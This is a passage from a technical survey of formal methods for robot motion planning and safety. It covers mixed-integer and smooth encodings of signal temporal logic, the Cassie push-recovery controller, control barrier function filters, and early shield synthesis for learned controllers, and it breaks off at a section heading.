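A final constraint sets the complete rule's variable to 1. For "eventually", at least one z_t must then be 1, and the solver chooses which. Nested rules work the same way, with the inner formula's z replacing z_t in the outer one. The problem is now a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns are real numbers and others must be whole numbers.

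The same device can compute robustness. For "eventually", Tumova and colleagues write the maximum ρ of the values μ(x_t) with a binary variable δ_t for each step:

ρ ≥ μ(x_t) for every t

ρ ≤ μ(x_t) + M (1 − δ_t) for every t

δ₁ + … + δ_m ≥ 1

In the delivery robot's log, the values for reaching the ward rose from −23 to −1 at 50 seconds and 0.6 at 60 seconds. If the solver sets δ to 1 at 50 seconds, the second line requires ρ to be at most −1, but the first requires it to be at least 0.6. Both lines hold only if δ is 1 at 60 seconds, which gives ρ = 0.6. "Always" needs the minimum instead of the maximum, so the inequalities with ρ change direction.

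Computing a rule's robustness can take far longer than computing only whether the rule is satisfied. Raman and colleagues tested both encodings on four short rules over 30 time steps, using a system with no dynamics. On three of the rules, the solver needed less than 0.14 seconds with either encoding. On the fourth, which nests two "eventually" operators inside a third, it needed 0.2 seconds with the yes-or-no encoding and 238.6 seconds with the robustness encoding. Belta and Sadraddini avoid the extra binary variables of the robustness encoding. They rewrite the rule so that it contains no negations, then use one number ρ for all the inequalities, with the constraint μ(x_t) + M (1 − z_t) ≥ ρ. The robustness is the largest ρ for which the program has a solution.

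### What 4,000 binary variables cost

Some rules need no binary variables. To stay inside a rectangular room, for example, a robot must satisfy all four of the room's inequalities at every step. Raman and colleagues prove that rules made only of linear inequalities, "and" and "always" keep a convex problem convex, so a solver can handle it in polynomial time. Staying out of a rectangle is harder, because the robot must be to the left of it, to the right of it, above it or below it, and the solver needs binary variables to choose among these options. With one for each side at each step, five rectangular obstacles over 200 steps need 5 × 4 × 200 = 4,000 binary variables, which can be set in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways.

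Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of binary values. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and no real plan can have a lower objective value than its solution. The solver then fixes one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solves both relaxed problems, and continues branching. It discards a branch as soon as the branch's lowest possible objective value exceeds that of a plan it has already found. If it can discard large branches early, it finishes quickly. In the worst case it can discard almost nothing, and the solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables but only polynomially with the number of continuous ones, so an extra joint adds much less time than an extra obstacle. Belta and Sadraddini warn that solving times are unreliable in practice, because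 some large problems are solved surprisingly fast while others that look harmless take too long.

The constant M is part of the reason. With M = 100, the relaxed problem can set the variables for an obstacle's four sides to 1/4 each. They add up to 1, as the "or" requires, but each inequality allows the robot to be up to 75 m on the wrong side. The relaxed path goes straight through the obstacle, so its cost is a poor estimate of the cost of a real detour. A smaller M helps, and another encoding gives the tightest possible relaxation of each single choice. But Wolff and Murray found that this encoding was sometimes slower, because it adds continuous variables. It also cannot keep the relaxed path out of an obstacle in the middle of a room, since every point of the obstacle lies on a line between two free points.

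A solver that runs to completion finds the best plan for the given time steps if the equations of motion and the rule's inequalities are linear, the cost is linear or convex quadratic, and all the time intervals are bounded. If no plan satisfies the rule, the solver proves this and can return the plan with the smallest violation. Grid-based methods rarely achieve this, because the quality of their best plan is limited by the size of the grid cells.

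The delivery robot meets these conditions only after some simplification. Its forward motion, v cos θ, and the half-metre circle around a person are both nonlinear. Engineers can replace the motion with several linear pieces and the circle with a polygon, but each piece and each side adds binary variables. For rules without a time limit, they have to make the plan repeat after some number of steps, which they find by trial. The solver can then miss a plan that satisfies the rule but never repeats.

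### Deciding by region

Tying decisions to regions of the floor instead of moments in time can reduce their number. A graph of convex sets covers the free space with convex regions, and the solver has to choose only which regions the robot passes through and in what order. A straight line between any two points in a convex region stays inside it, so the curve within a region needs no binary variables. In 2023 Kurtz and Lin combined such graphs with the product automata used for LTL, so that a shortest path through the product also satisfies the formula. The hospital's product automaton has 13 reachable pairs and 23 transitions. If every place is convex and empty, 23 binary variables are enough, one for each transition, whether the drive takes one minute or ten.

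Tumova and colleagues explain why such problems are easier than their number of binary variables suggests. A solver can let the variables take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting continuous problem and round the result, because this relaxation is tight for shortest-path problems. If the relaxed solution assigns 0.97 to one door and 0.03 to another, the first door is very probably the right one. The gain depends on the floor plan, however, because a corridor full of trolleys must be divided into many more regions than an empty one.

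The LTL automaton has no clock, so deadlines cannot affect the path through the graph. Lin and colleagues added time bounds in 2025 with logic network flow, a method that produces tighter mixed-integer programs for STL.

### Replacing the minimum with a smooth function

In 2017, Pant and colleagues removed the binary variables altogether. Many solvers for nonlinear problems use slopes to change every unknown slightly in the direction that improves the result. This method works poorly for robustness. In the robot's log, the robustness of keeping half a metre from people depends only on the smallest reading, at 30 seconds. A small change to the path at 20 seconds has no effect on it, and the slope jumps as soon as a different reading becomes the smallest.

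The remedy is to replace the minimum and maximum with smooth functions. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust-Locomotion-by-Logic*, use these, written here for two values:

smooth min = −(1/k) · ln(e^(−kρ₁) + e^(−kρ₂))

smooth max = (ρ₁e^(kρ₁) + ρ₂e^(kρ₂)) / (e^(kρ₁) + e^(kρ₂))

The constant k controls how closely they follow the exact functions. The log's two robustness values were 0.6 for reaching the ward and 0.2 for keeping away from people:

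| | Minimum of 0.6 and 0.2 | Maximum of 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Smooth, k = 10 | 0.198 | 0.593 |
| Smooth, k = 1 | −0.313 | 0.439 |

Neither smooth value ever exceeds the exact one. A plan whose smooth robustness is at least zero therefore has an exact robustness of at least zero, which makes the method sound. An approximation that could exceed the exact value would not guarantee this. Suppose the robot has two chances to reach its goal and misses it by 5 cm both times, so ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both −0.05. Another common smooth maximum, (1/k) · ln(e^(kρ₁) + e^(kρ₂)), gives +0.019 for k = 10, and the planner would accept a plan that fails. Because the method's smooth values can be too low, it sometimes reports a violation when the rule is satisfied. With k = 1, the smooth robustness of the logged run is negative for a rule that the run satisfies by 20 cm.

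Smooth functions also allow curved obstacles and nonlinear motion, and they scale to robots with more dimensions. But a gradient-based solver finds only the best plan near its starting guess. Suppose a trolley stands in a corridor 3 m wide, leaving a gap of 0.8 m on its left and 1.6 m on its right, and the robot's centre has to stay 0.5 m from everything. The best path on the left has robustness −0.1 and the best on the right +0.3. If the solver starts with a path on the left, it moves the path to the middle of that gap and stops, because getting to the right would mean moving the path through the trolley, where the robustness falls to −0.8. A negative result therefore doesn't show that the task is impossible. A mixed-integer solver would have compared both sides. Tumova and colleagues note that the smooth method needs a good first guess, often one that already satisfies the rule.

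Takayama and colleagues (2025), like others before them, replace the difficult problem with convex ones that solvers can handle quickly, even when the original dynamics and inequalities are not convex. Each replacement is accurate only locally, so these methods also end at a local optimum.

### A two-legged robot that catches itself

Gu and colleagues used the smooth encoding on Cassie, a walking robot with 20 degrees of freedom. When Cassie is pushed, it must choose where to step within a fraction of a second to avoid falling. Their controller uses model predictive control, which means it plans a short time ahead, starts to carry out the plan, then measures the robot's state and plans again. It does this 50 times a second. A second controller works out the joint movements and corrects them 2,000 times a second.

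The plan comes from a simplified model, an inverted pendulum, in which all of the robot's mass sits at one point, 0.8 m above the ground, on a weightless leg. The point accelerates away from the standing foot at its horizontal distance from the foot times g/0.8, or about 12.3 per second squared. At 5 cm to one side, the acceleration is about 0.6 m/s², and it grows as the point moves further out. The robot stops this by putting its other foot down in the right place, and distance is then measured from that foot. Gu and colleagues add the position of the swinging foot to the model so that the planner can also detect when the legs would collide.

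The rule has two parts:

F[last step] (over the foot ∧ within the stable region) ∧ G (foot between the treadmill's edges).

The condition "over the foot" holds when the mass passes over the standing foot in the walking direction. At that moment, eight inequalities must hold, four for forward motion and four for sideways motion. They limit the speed of the mass and how far from the middle of the step this moment may fall. Robustness is highest when the motion matches the normal gait, which has 0.4-second steps and a speed of 0.6 m/s.

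"Eventually" matters because a push changes when this moment occurs. A push from the front may keep the mass from passing over the foot during that step, and a push from behind may carry it past the next foot before that foot lands. A constraint tied to a fixed time would then be useless, so the rule lets the solver choose the time. It applies only to the last planned step, so the robot can use the earlier ones to recover. If the rule holds, the pendulum could come to a complete stop within three steps.

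Each plan covers the current step and the next two, with 21 points in time. The solver chooses where the feet land, how the swinging foot moves and how long each step takes, between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. It maximises the smooth robustness minus a small penalty for effort. Because the rule is part of the objective and not a constraint, the solver still produces a plan when a push is too strong for the rule to be met, and chooses the plan that violates the rule least. Fewer than 1% of the optimisations ended without a feasible plan. The group's earlier planner, which used LTL, enforced its rule strictly and could not handle pushes beyond a preset limit.

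Cassie sometimes has to cross its legs to recover from a sideways push. Simpler planners rule this out by confining each foot to a box. Gu and colleagues trained six small neural networks on a million leg positions to predict the distance between pairs of leg parts. The networks are about a thousand times faster than computing the distances from the joint angles. Their predictions are off by 2 mm on average and 3 cm at worst. The planner keeps the parts at least 3 cm apart, so the worst error would use up the whole margin.

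In a detailed simulation, the researchers pushed Cassie with short bursts of force. They counted a run as a failure if the robot fell, exceeded a joint limit, hit its own leg or drifted too far sideways. The new controller withstood more force than a leading foot-placement controller, a predictive controller without STL, and the earlier LTL planner. The difference was greatest when the robot had to cross its legs. The smooth encoding was also faster than a mixed-integer version. The comparison with the predictive controller is better evidence for the rule itself than the comparison with the foot-placement controller, which can neither cross the legs nor vary step length and so differs in more than the logic.

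Tests of how much the real Cassie could withstand used a platform that shifts and tilts like a ship's deck, and a separate machine that exerts larger forces. Cassie kept walking under both horizontal and tilting disturbances. The controller also handled stepping stones, and slopes it had no information about. These results are experimental and don't follow from a proof, because the rule applies to the pendulum model rather than to Cassie itself. The pendulum's height is constant, for example, while Cassie's varied by up to 4 cm.

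### What replanning does to the guarantee

A robot that replans after every command can break a rule even if each of its plans satisfies it. Suppose the rule is "reach the ward within 60 seconds" and the controller solves the same problem afresh every second. Each plan could have the robot arrive at the last moment, so the robot could put off the visit forever. Raman and colleagues prevent this by including the run so far in each new problem. After 20 seconds, the first 20 seconds of the run are fixed and the robot has 40 left. For a rule of the form "always φ", where φ takes at most H steps to check, their controller remembers the last H steps and plans 2H steps in total.

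When the controller replans repeatedly, the resulting infinite run provably satisfies the rule if the controller can predict exactly the disturbances over the whole horizon and every optimisation problem has a solution. The second condition can fail even without disturbances. For example, a robot might drive at 1 m/s, brake at up to 2 m/s², look 0.2 seconds ahead and replan every 0.1 seconds. When it is 21 cm from a wall, it can plan to continue at full speed, since it will still be 1 cm away when the plan ends. A tenth of a second later it is 11 cm away. Even with full braking it would travel 16 cm in the next 0.2 seconds, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

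The usual remedy is a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a state from which the robot can keep obeying the rule, such as standing still in front of the wall. For complicated rules, finding the set of such states usually takes too much computation. Belta and Sadraddini describe an exception, a road network of 84 links with rules for its traffic lights and queues. Solving one mixed-integer program with 5,981 variables, 1,236 of them binary, produced a suitable set in 8.6 seconds, and in simulation every later optimisation problem had a solution. The computation relied on the fact that more vehicles at the start never lead to fewer later, and few robots have a similar property.

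*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also uses terminal constraints to shorten the problem. The method splits the rule into parts that apply to separate periods and solves one part at a time. Each part must end in a set of states from which the next part is still feasible, and the method computes a cautious approximation of that set. If the plan with 4,000 binary variables could be split into four equal periods, each would have 1,000.

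Cassie's controller has no such proof. Each plan includes a recovery in the last step of its horizon, but the horizon moves forward with the robot, so every plan could satisfy the rule without the robot ever recovering. Only the experiments show that the robot does recover.

### What happens between the time steps

The solver checks the rule only at the planned time steps. If these are one second apart and the robot moves at 1 m/s, the plan can place it 20 cm in front of a 60 cm trolley at one step and 20 cm behind it at the next, and the solver will not detect the collision in between. Such gaps are more dangerous in optimisation than in checking a recorded log, because the straight line through the obstacle is usually also the path that minimises the objective. The problem arises with "always" rules, but not with "eventually" rules, which need only one planned position inside the goal.

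A larger margin closes the gap, as it does for a recorded log. At 1 m/s and one step per second, the engineer has to require a robustness of more than 50 cm instead of more than 0. With ten steps per second, 5 cm is enough, but the problem has ten times as many binary variables. For a 20-second drive past five rectangular obstacles, that means 4,000 binaries instead of 400. The 50 cm margin needs fewer binaries, but it may close off a doorway that the robot could easily have used.

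The same gap exists in the plans for Cassie. In its normal gait, the swinging foot travels about 48 cm in 0.4 seconds, which is roughly 7 cm between consecutive planned points, while the planner keeps the legs only 3 cm apart. In the simulations, a separate program checked for collisions throughout each run, using the whole body's movement and a simplified leg shape.

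## Barrier functions that keep a robot inside a safe set, 2014 to 2026

A control barrier function limits a robot's motor command at every moment so that the robot never leaves a set of safe states. It uses only the robot's present state and works without a plan. An optimised plan, by contrast, constrains the robot only at the plan's time steps, up to the last one.

A set of states is forward invariant if a robot that starts in it stays in it forever. Let h be a function of the state that is positive or zero exactly on the safe states, such as the gap between the robot and a wall. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that if the slope of h is nonzero wherever h = 0, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at those points, meaning that h does not fall while the robot is on the edge of the set. This condition does not specify how the robot should approach the edge. In the 2000s researchers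 verified hybrid systems with barrier certificates, which require ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the set. That is far too strict for a controller, since the robot could never move closer to the wall.

In 2014 Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada proposed a less restrictive kind of barrier in *Control barrier function based quadratic programs with application to adaptive cruise control*. In its present form, the condition is

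ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (Any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero also works.) If h falls as fast as this allows, it decays exponentially, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, and on the edge the condition is the same as Nagumo's. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, showed that under mild conditions the requirement is also necessary, so it excludes no safe set that some controller could maintain. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, point out a practical benefit. If noise pushes the robot out of the set, h is negative, the condition forces it to rise, and the robot returns.

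For a robot with dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule gives ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u. The condition is therefore a linear inequality in the command u, even if the dynamics are nonlinear. The function h is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality.

### The speed limit in front of a wall

Suppose the delivery robot's software sets its speed u directly and h is the gap to a wall. Then ḣ = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the wall and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. If it always drives at the limit, the gap shrinks from 2 m to 27 cm in two seconds and to 10 cm in three, but it never reaches zero.

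The hospital can keep its existing planner and add a filter between the planner and the motors. The filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh.

Here u_nom is the planner's command. If it satisfies the constraint, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the constraint. For example, if the robot is 40 cm from the wall and the planner commands 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first component to 0.4 m/s and leaves the second unchanged.

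Each further obstacle adds one inequality, and the solver handles them all together. The surgical robot's original algorithm corrected for one boundary after another and let the tool slip through an acute corner. With both boundaries in one program, the nearest permitted velocity at the edge of the wedge is zero, so the tool stops. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines six barriers for a heavy-duty arm. Two keep the arm a safety margin away from a wall and a ceiling, and four keep its lift and tilt actuators from reaching the ends of their strokes.

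The filter computes a new command only at intervals, and the robot keeps its last speed in between. Over an interval Δt the gap can shrink from h to (1 − αΔt)h, so α must not exceed 1/Δt. With ten updates a second and α = 20, a robot 10 cm from the wall could drive at 2 m/s and hit the wall before the next update.

### When the command is an acceleration

A heavy robot cannot change its speed instantly, so a better model has the acceleration a as its input. The gap then no longer works as a barrier function, because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain a, and the program cannot satisfy the inequality by choosing a. The acceleration appears only when the gap is differentiated a second time. Morton and Pavone (2025) find the same difference in robot arms in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*. For joint limits and collisions, one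 differentiation is enough if the controller commands joint velocities, but torque commands need two.

One solution is to subtract the braking distance, as in the dL proofs, so that h = gap − v²/(2b). The condition then becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1, a robot that drives at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² may keep its speed when it is 1.25 m from the wall. At 1 m it must slow down at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 0.25 m it must brake fully. As long as h is not negative, the condition never requires more braking than the robot can deliver.

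The other solution is a high-order barrier function, which needs no formula for the braking distance. It keeps h = gap, defines h₂ = ḣ + α₁h and requires ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂h₂. If h₂ stays non-negative, then ḣ ≥ −α₁h, so h stays non-negative too. In front of the wall this gives

a ≤ α₁α₂ · gap − (α₁ + α₂)v.

Nothing in this inequality depends on how strong the brakes are. With α₁ = 4, it treats any speed up to four times the gap as safe:

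| Gap (m) | Speed that h₂ ≥ 0 allows (m/s) | Speed from which the robot can stop in time (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

When the robot is half a metre from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the inequality requires it to brake at 8 m/s², four times its maximum. With α₁ = 1, the required braking never exceeds 2 m/s² at speeds up to 2 m/s, but the robot has to cover the last stretch very slowly.

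In 2019, Ames and colleagues used second-order barriers to make a simulated two-legged robot, DURUS, walk across stepping stones. Missing a stone by a few centimetres would make the robot fall. The foot has to be on the stone only at the end of a step, but a barrier has to hold at every moment. The researchers therefore required the moving foot to stay inside one circle and outside another throughout the step, and placed the circles so that every permitted path ends on the stone.

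### Deadlines as shrinking regions

A barrier function enforces "always" rules. For "eventually" rules, control engineers use a control Lyapunov function V, which is positive outside the goal region and zero or negative inside it. At every state outside the goal, some command must make V fall. For the ward, V could be the distance to the delivery point minus 1 m.

The safety and Lyapunov conditions fit into the same quadratic program, but they can conflict. Ames and colleagues resolved this in 2017 by making safety a hard constraint and allowing violations of the Lyapunov condition with a penalty. In their cruise-control example, the car drives at the driver's set speed unless a slower car ahead makes that unsafe.

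With this order of priority, the robot may never reach its goal. Suppose a long trolley stands broadside between the robot and the ward it is heading for. The planner commands the robot straight towards the ward, and the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the trolley. The robot moves along the trolley until it is directly opposite the ward, then stops there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, as well as endless loops and trajectories that run off without bound. To get round the trolley, the robot needs a planner that looks further ahead.

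A Lyapunov function also sets no deadline. In 2018 Lindemann and Dimarogonas, in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, combined both kinds of condition in a barrier that changes with time:

b(x, t) = γ(t) − distance to the goal.

Here γ(t) is the distance permitted at time t. Suppose the robot starts 11 m from the goal and must be within 1 m of it in 10 seconds. With γ(t) = 11 − t, the permitted distance shrinks by 1 m each second, and b is zero at the start. If b never becomes negative, the robot is at most 1 m from the goal after 10 seconds. The condition ḃ ≥ −αb requires the robot to approach the goal at a speed of at least 1 − αb. With α = 1, a robot exactly on schedule must approach at 1 m/s or more, but one that is half a metre ahead needs only 0.5 m/s.

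Suppose a robot starts 11 m from its goal and must be within 1 m of it after 10 seconds, and γ(t) is the greatest distance permitted at time t. If γ shrinks by 1 m every second, a robot limited to 0.8 m/s is 10.2 m away after one second, when only 10 m is permitted, and 3 m away at the deadline. No other γ would help, because the robot needs 12.5 seconds to cover the ten metres. But a poor choice of γ can make a feasible deadline look impossible. A robot with a top speed of 1.2 m/s can cover the distance in 8.3 seconds, but the exponential schedule γ(t) = 11e^(−0.24t), which also shrinks from 11 m to 1 m in 10 seconds, requires 2.6 m/s at the start.

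Lindemann and Dimarogonas avoid this problem by assuming unlimited commands and a robot that can move in any direction. The second assumption excludes the wheeled delivery robot. In *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2022) construct barriers for robots with limited actuators.

The 2018 method covers "always", "eventually" and "until" with time intervals, applied to inequalities joined by "and". It can also join several such rules by "and", using the smooth minimum from the Cassie planner with k = 1. The controller drops each part of the combined rule once its deadline has passed. Otherwise, a robot that had to be at the pharmacy within the first minute would have to stay there when the next part sent it to the ward. The method does not cover nested temporal operators, such as those in the response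 to a kitchen call, F[0,600] G[0,300] kitchen, though Buyukkocak and colleagues allow some nesting.

In return, the method needs little computation. Its quadratic program has no binary variables, and the program's size does not depend on the length of the task. In a simulation, five robots had to meet, take over tasks from one another and reach places on time over 90 seconds. Each quadratic program took 5 ms on average on a two-core 1.8 GHz computer, and the controller ran at 100 Hz, which allowed 10 ms. Lindemann and Dimarogonas later derived decentralised controllers for teams whose robots influence one another's motion, in *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2021).

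Even a formula that joins two requirements with "and" can leave the program with no solution at some points. This can happen when an obstacle lies between the robot and its goal, because the slopes of the two barriers can cancel at a point on the line through the obstacle and the goal. The 2018 theorem excludes such formulas.

Disjunctions are harder to handle. The robustness of "reach the pharmacy or the ward" is the larger of two values, one for each room. Where the values are equal, as they are halfway between the rooms, their maximum has a kink and no single slope, so the condition ḃ ≥ −αb is undefined. The permitted region may also consist of two separate discs, one around each room. If one disc shrinks to nothing first, a robot inside it has nowhere permitted to go.

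Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*, keep the kink in the barrier function and solve several simple optimisation problems that exploit the smooth pieces on either side. Tumova and colleagues describe an approach that arranges the formula as a tree and works out which sets the robot must stay in during which intervals. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) aims to handle all of STL by keeping the robot inside tubes, which are regions that change over time.

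### Commands that do not exist

Barriers that are each sound on their own may together leave the robot with no permitted command. Suppose two people walk towards the delivery robot in the corridor at 1 m/s, one from the front and one from behind, and each is 1.2 m away. The half-metre rule gives each barrier a value of 0.7. With α = 1, the robot must reverse at 0.3 m/s or more to satisfy the barrier for the person in front, and drive forwards at 0.3 m/s or more to satisfy the barrier for the person behind, so the quadratic program has no solution.

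When no command satisfies every constraint, Morton and Pavone let the solver violate constraints at a large penalty. The robot still gets a command, usually a reasonable one, but they acknowledge that safety is no longer guaranteed. In a simulation with full dynamics, their torque-controlled arm stayed safe under 168 simultaneous constraints while the controller ran at over 1,000 Hz. *Can I join you?* (2026), on humanoids that join groups, strictly enforces both the barriers and the acceleration limits. It describes its filter as a safety intervention and claims no guarantee against collisions.

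It is better to know in advance whether the program can fail. For linear systems with linear safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact region in which the program has a solution. It also gives tests for whether changing the constants can help. One example is an object that moves under a commanded acceleration, like the robot in front of the wall.

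Another answer is to define the barrier through a backup manoeuvre that the robot can certainly perform. Let ρ(x) be the quantity that must stay non-negative, such as the gap to the wall. The barrier h(x) is the smallest value that ρ would take if the robot began the manoeuvre now. If the manoeuvre is full braking, h is again the function with the braking distance. Whenever h is non-negative, the manoeuvre is a permitted command, so the program always has a solution. For more complicated robots, software has to simulate the manoeuvre and calculate how its outcome changes with the starting state, which takes a lot of computation as the number of dimensions grows. *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies backup barriers to STL rules that require a robot to reach some places on time and avoid others.

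### Finding a valid function for many joints

A person could write down the right barrier function for the wall, but nobody knows a formula for one that keeps a walking robot from falling. If the dynamics are polynomial, software can search for a polynomial h and prove the required inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, which are never negative. Ames and colleagues report that this has worked for lane keeping and cruise control.

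Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the function directly. It starts with V(x) = ρ(x) at every point of a grid of states and repeatedly applies

V(x) ← min{ρ(x), max over u of V(state after one step)}.

When the values stop changing, V(x) is the smallest ρ the robot will encounter if it acts as well as it can from x onwards. If there is a disturbance, the computation also takes the minimum over everything the disturbance might do. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the robot can remain safe, up to the error of the grid. In the wall example, the procedure finds the braking distance without being given the formula.

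Like the planners' grids, this grid becomes too large for computers to handle as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 points per dimension, a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state would need 10⁷² points. Researchers who apply the method to legged robots therefore simplify the robot model first. *Shield-Loco* (2026) compares its own filter with a Hamilton-Jacobi filter and a barrier filter, both of which treat a quadruped as a unicycle, a body with a position and a heading. That model has no feet, although the task is to avoid stepping on phones, packages and cables. The *Shield-Loco* filter adjusts the planned footholds instead and spends most of its computing time simulating what would happen next.

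Barrier functions were meant to avoid computing reachable sets, but engineers still have to find the function h. One option is to train a neural network as h, penalising it wherever it gives an unsafe state a positive value or wherever no available command satisfies the barrier condition. The trained network can handle many joints and is quick to evaluate, but training checks the condition only at sampled states. For an arm with 14 state variables, a million samples are as sparse as a grid with fewer than three points per dimension. Until somebody proves that the condition also holds between the samples, the network is only a candidate barrier function. Tumova and colleagues describe finding valid barrier functions under input limits as an open problem, though researchers have also begun to train barriers for temporal logic tasks.

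### Legs, arms and simplified models

Most filters on legged robots in 2025 and 2026 use a model in which the robot's velocity is the input, as in the first wall example. A separate controller turns the filtered velocity into steps. This makes the filter small enough to run on the robot and avoids the need for a model of the legs, but the guarantee applies to the real robot only if it follows the commanded velocity.

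These robots also have to construct h from sensor data. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) does this by solving Poisson's equation, Δh = f with f negative, in the free space around the robot, with h = 0 at every obstacle. The solution resembles a sheet that is fixed along the obstacles and pushed up from below. In an empty corridor 2 m wide, h is proportional to x(2 − x), where x is the distance in metres from one wall, so h is zero at both walls and largest in the middle. One smooth function covers all the obstacles, whatever their shape. In the experiments, the software divided a 3 × 3 m area into 120 × 120 cells and updated h from camera images about ten times a second while people moved obstacles around a quadruped.

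*Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) combines this function with two filters. A predictive filter plans a short safe path so the robot does not get stuck as it would behind the trolley. A faster filter then corrects each velocity command, because the prediction may be wrong about where obstacles will move. Both filters use only the robot's position, heading and velocity. In tests, quadrupeds and humanoids running the system avoided moving obstacles with onboard sensors and computers.

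The map mattered as much as the filter. When the researchers rolled a ball through the scene, a map of the raw sensor readings marked only 11% of the occupied cells, and a standard map that accumulates evidence over time marked 25%. Their own map, which also smooths the readings over neighbouring cells, marked 98%. If an obstacle is missing from the map, h is positive there, so the filter lets the robot walk into it.

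*Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) places the same kind of filter between two learned controllers, one that chooses a velocity and one that moves the legs. It uses 5 cm cells and α = 0.75, so the humanoid may approach an obstacle at up to 0.75 m/s when h is 1 m. The filter is meant to handle obstacles unlike those in the training data.

If a robot's tracking error is bounded, the robot can leave the safe set only by a bounded amount. Control engineers call this property input-to-state safety. For example, if the robot always moves towards the wall 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, then ḣ can be as low as −αh − 0.1. With α = 1, h may fall to −0.1, so the robot can cross the boundary by up to 10 cm. Placing the boundary 10 cm in front of the wall keeps the robot from going past the wall. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State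 Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses input-to-state safety to extend safety from a model of joint positions and velocities to the full dynamics of TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints. Tests on the real robot covered balancing on one leg, workspace limits for both hands during tai chi movements, and avoiding obstacles while a person controlled the robot remotely.

A barrier filter can fail when its model leaves out a source of error. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a Unitree Go2 quadruped had to cross a slippery course, 3 m long and 1 m wide, that sloped to one side. It consistently slid out of the permitted area, both without a filter and with an ordinary barrier filter that assumed no disturbance. The researchers then recorded 5,000 steps of motion on the course and built a filter that allowed for the measured slipping. With this filter, the robot succeeded in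 four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the data came from the same course as the test.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) uses the full 36-dimensional state of the Go2 and changes the target positions of its 12 joints, which a simple controller follows at 50 Hz. The robot has to jump across a 25 cm gap. A filter that only prevented falls rarely let it complete the jump, since staying on the near side is safe. With a filter that also required it to reach the far side, the robot often crossed the gap but failed the landing. A third filter, which also required it to stay safe after landing, had a significantly higher success rate over 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, and the real robot repeated the jump. These success rates were measured and come without a proof.

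Humanoids that work with their hands raise a further problem because they have to touch some of the objects around them. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator controls the robot remotely while a camera on the robot detects obstacles for the filter. The operator selects the object to handle, and the filter leaves it out of the constraints. If the operator selects the wrong object, the filter no longer protects that object.

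## Shields around learned controllers, 2015 to 2026

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts a controller, usually a neural network, to collect more reward. Nothing inside the finished network corresponds to a rule such as "stay out of the stairwell". Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, point out that most methods for verifying such controllers either cannot handle their size or cannot prove that a rule holds forever. The methods also need the network's parameters, which a hospital that bought its robot may not have. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and check each action it proposes before the robot carries it out.

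The idea is older than today's learned controllers. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one. A decision module keeps the high-performance controller running as long as the simple one could still take over safely, and switches to the simple one just before a safe takeover becomes impossible. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws based on those of the older 747.

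A shield replaces single actions and lets the learned controller continue, whereas Simplex hands the whole task to the simple controller. In 2015, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced shield synthesis, which computes a shield from a temporal-logic specification and makes it intervene as little as possible. Barrier filters do the same job for continuous commands. The model behind a shield needs to include only what matters for the rule. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, give this as their reason for not synthesising a complete controller for a walking robot. A finite model of terrain, foot contact and disturbances would be too crude or too large, and goals such as an efficient path are hard to write in temporal logic.

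### Which actions a shield permits

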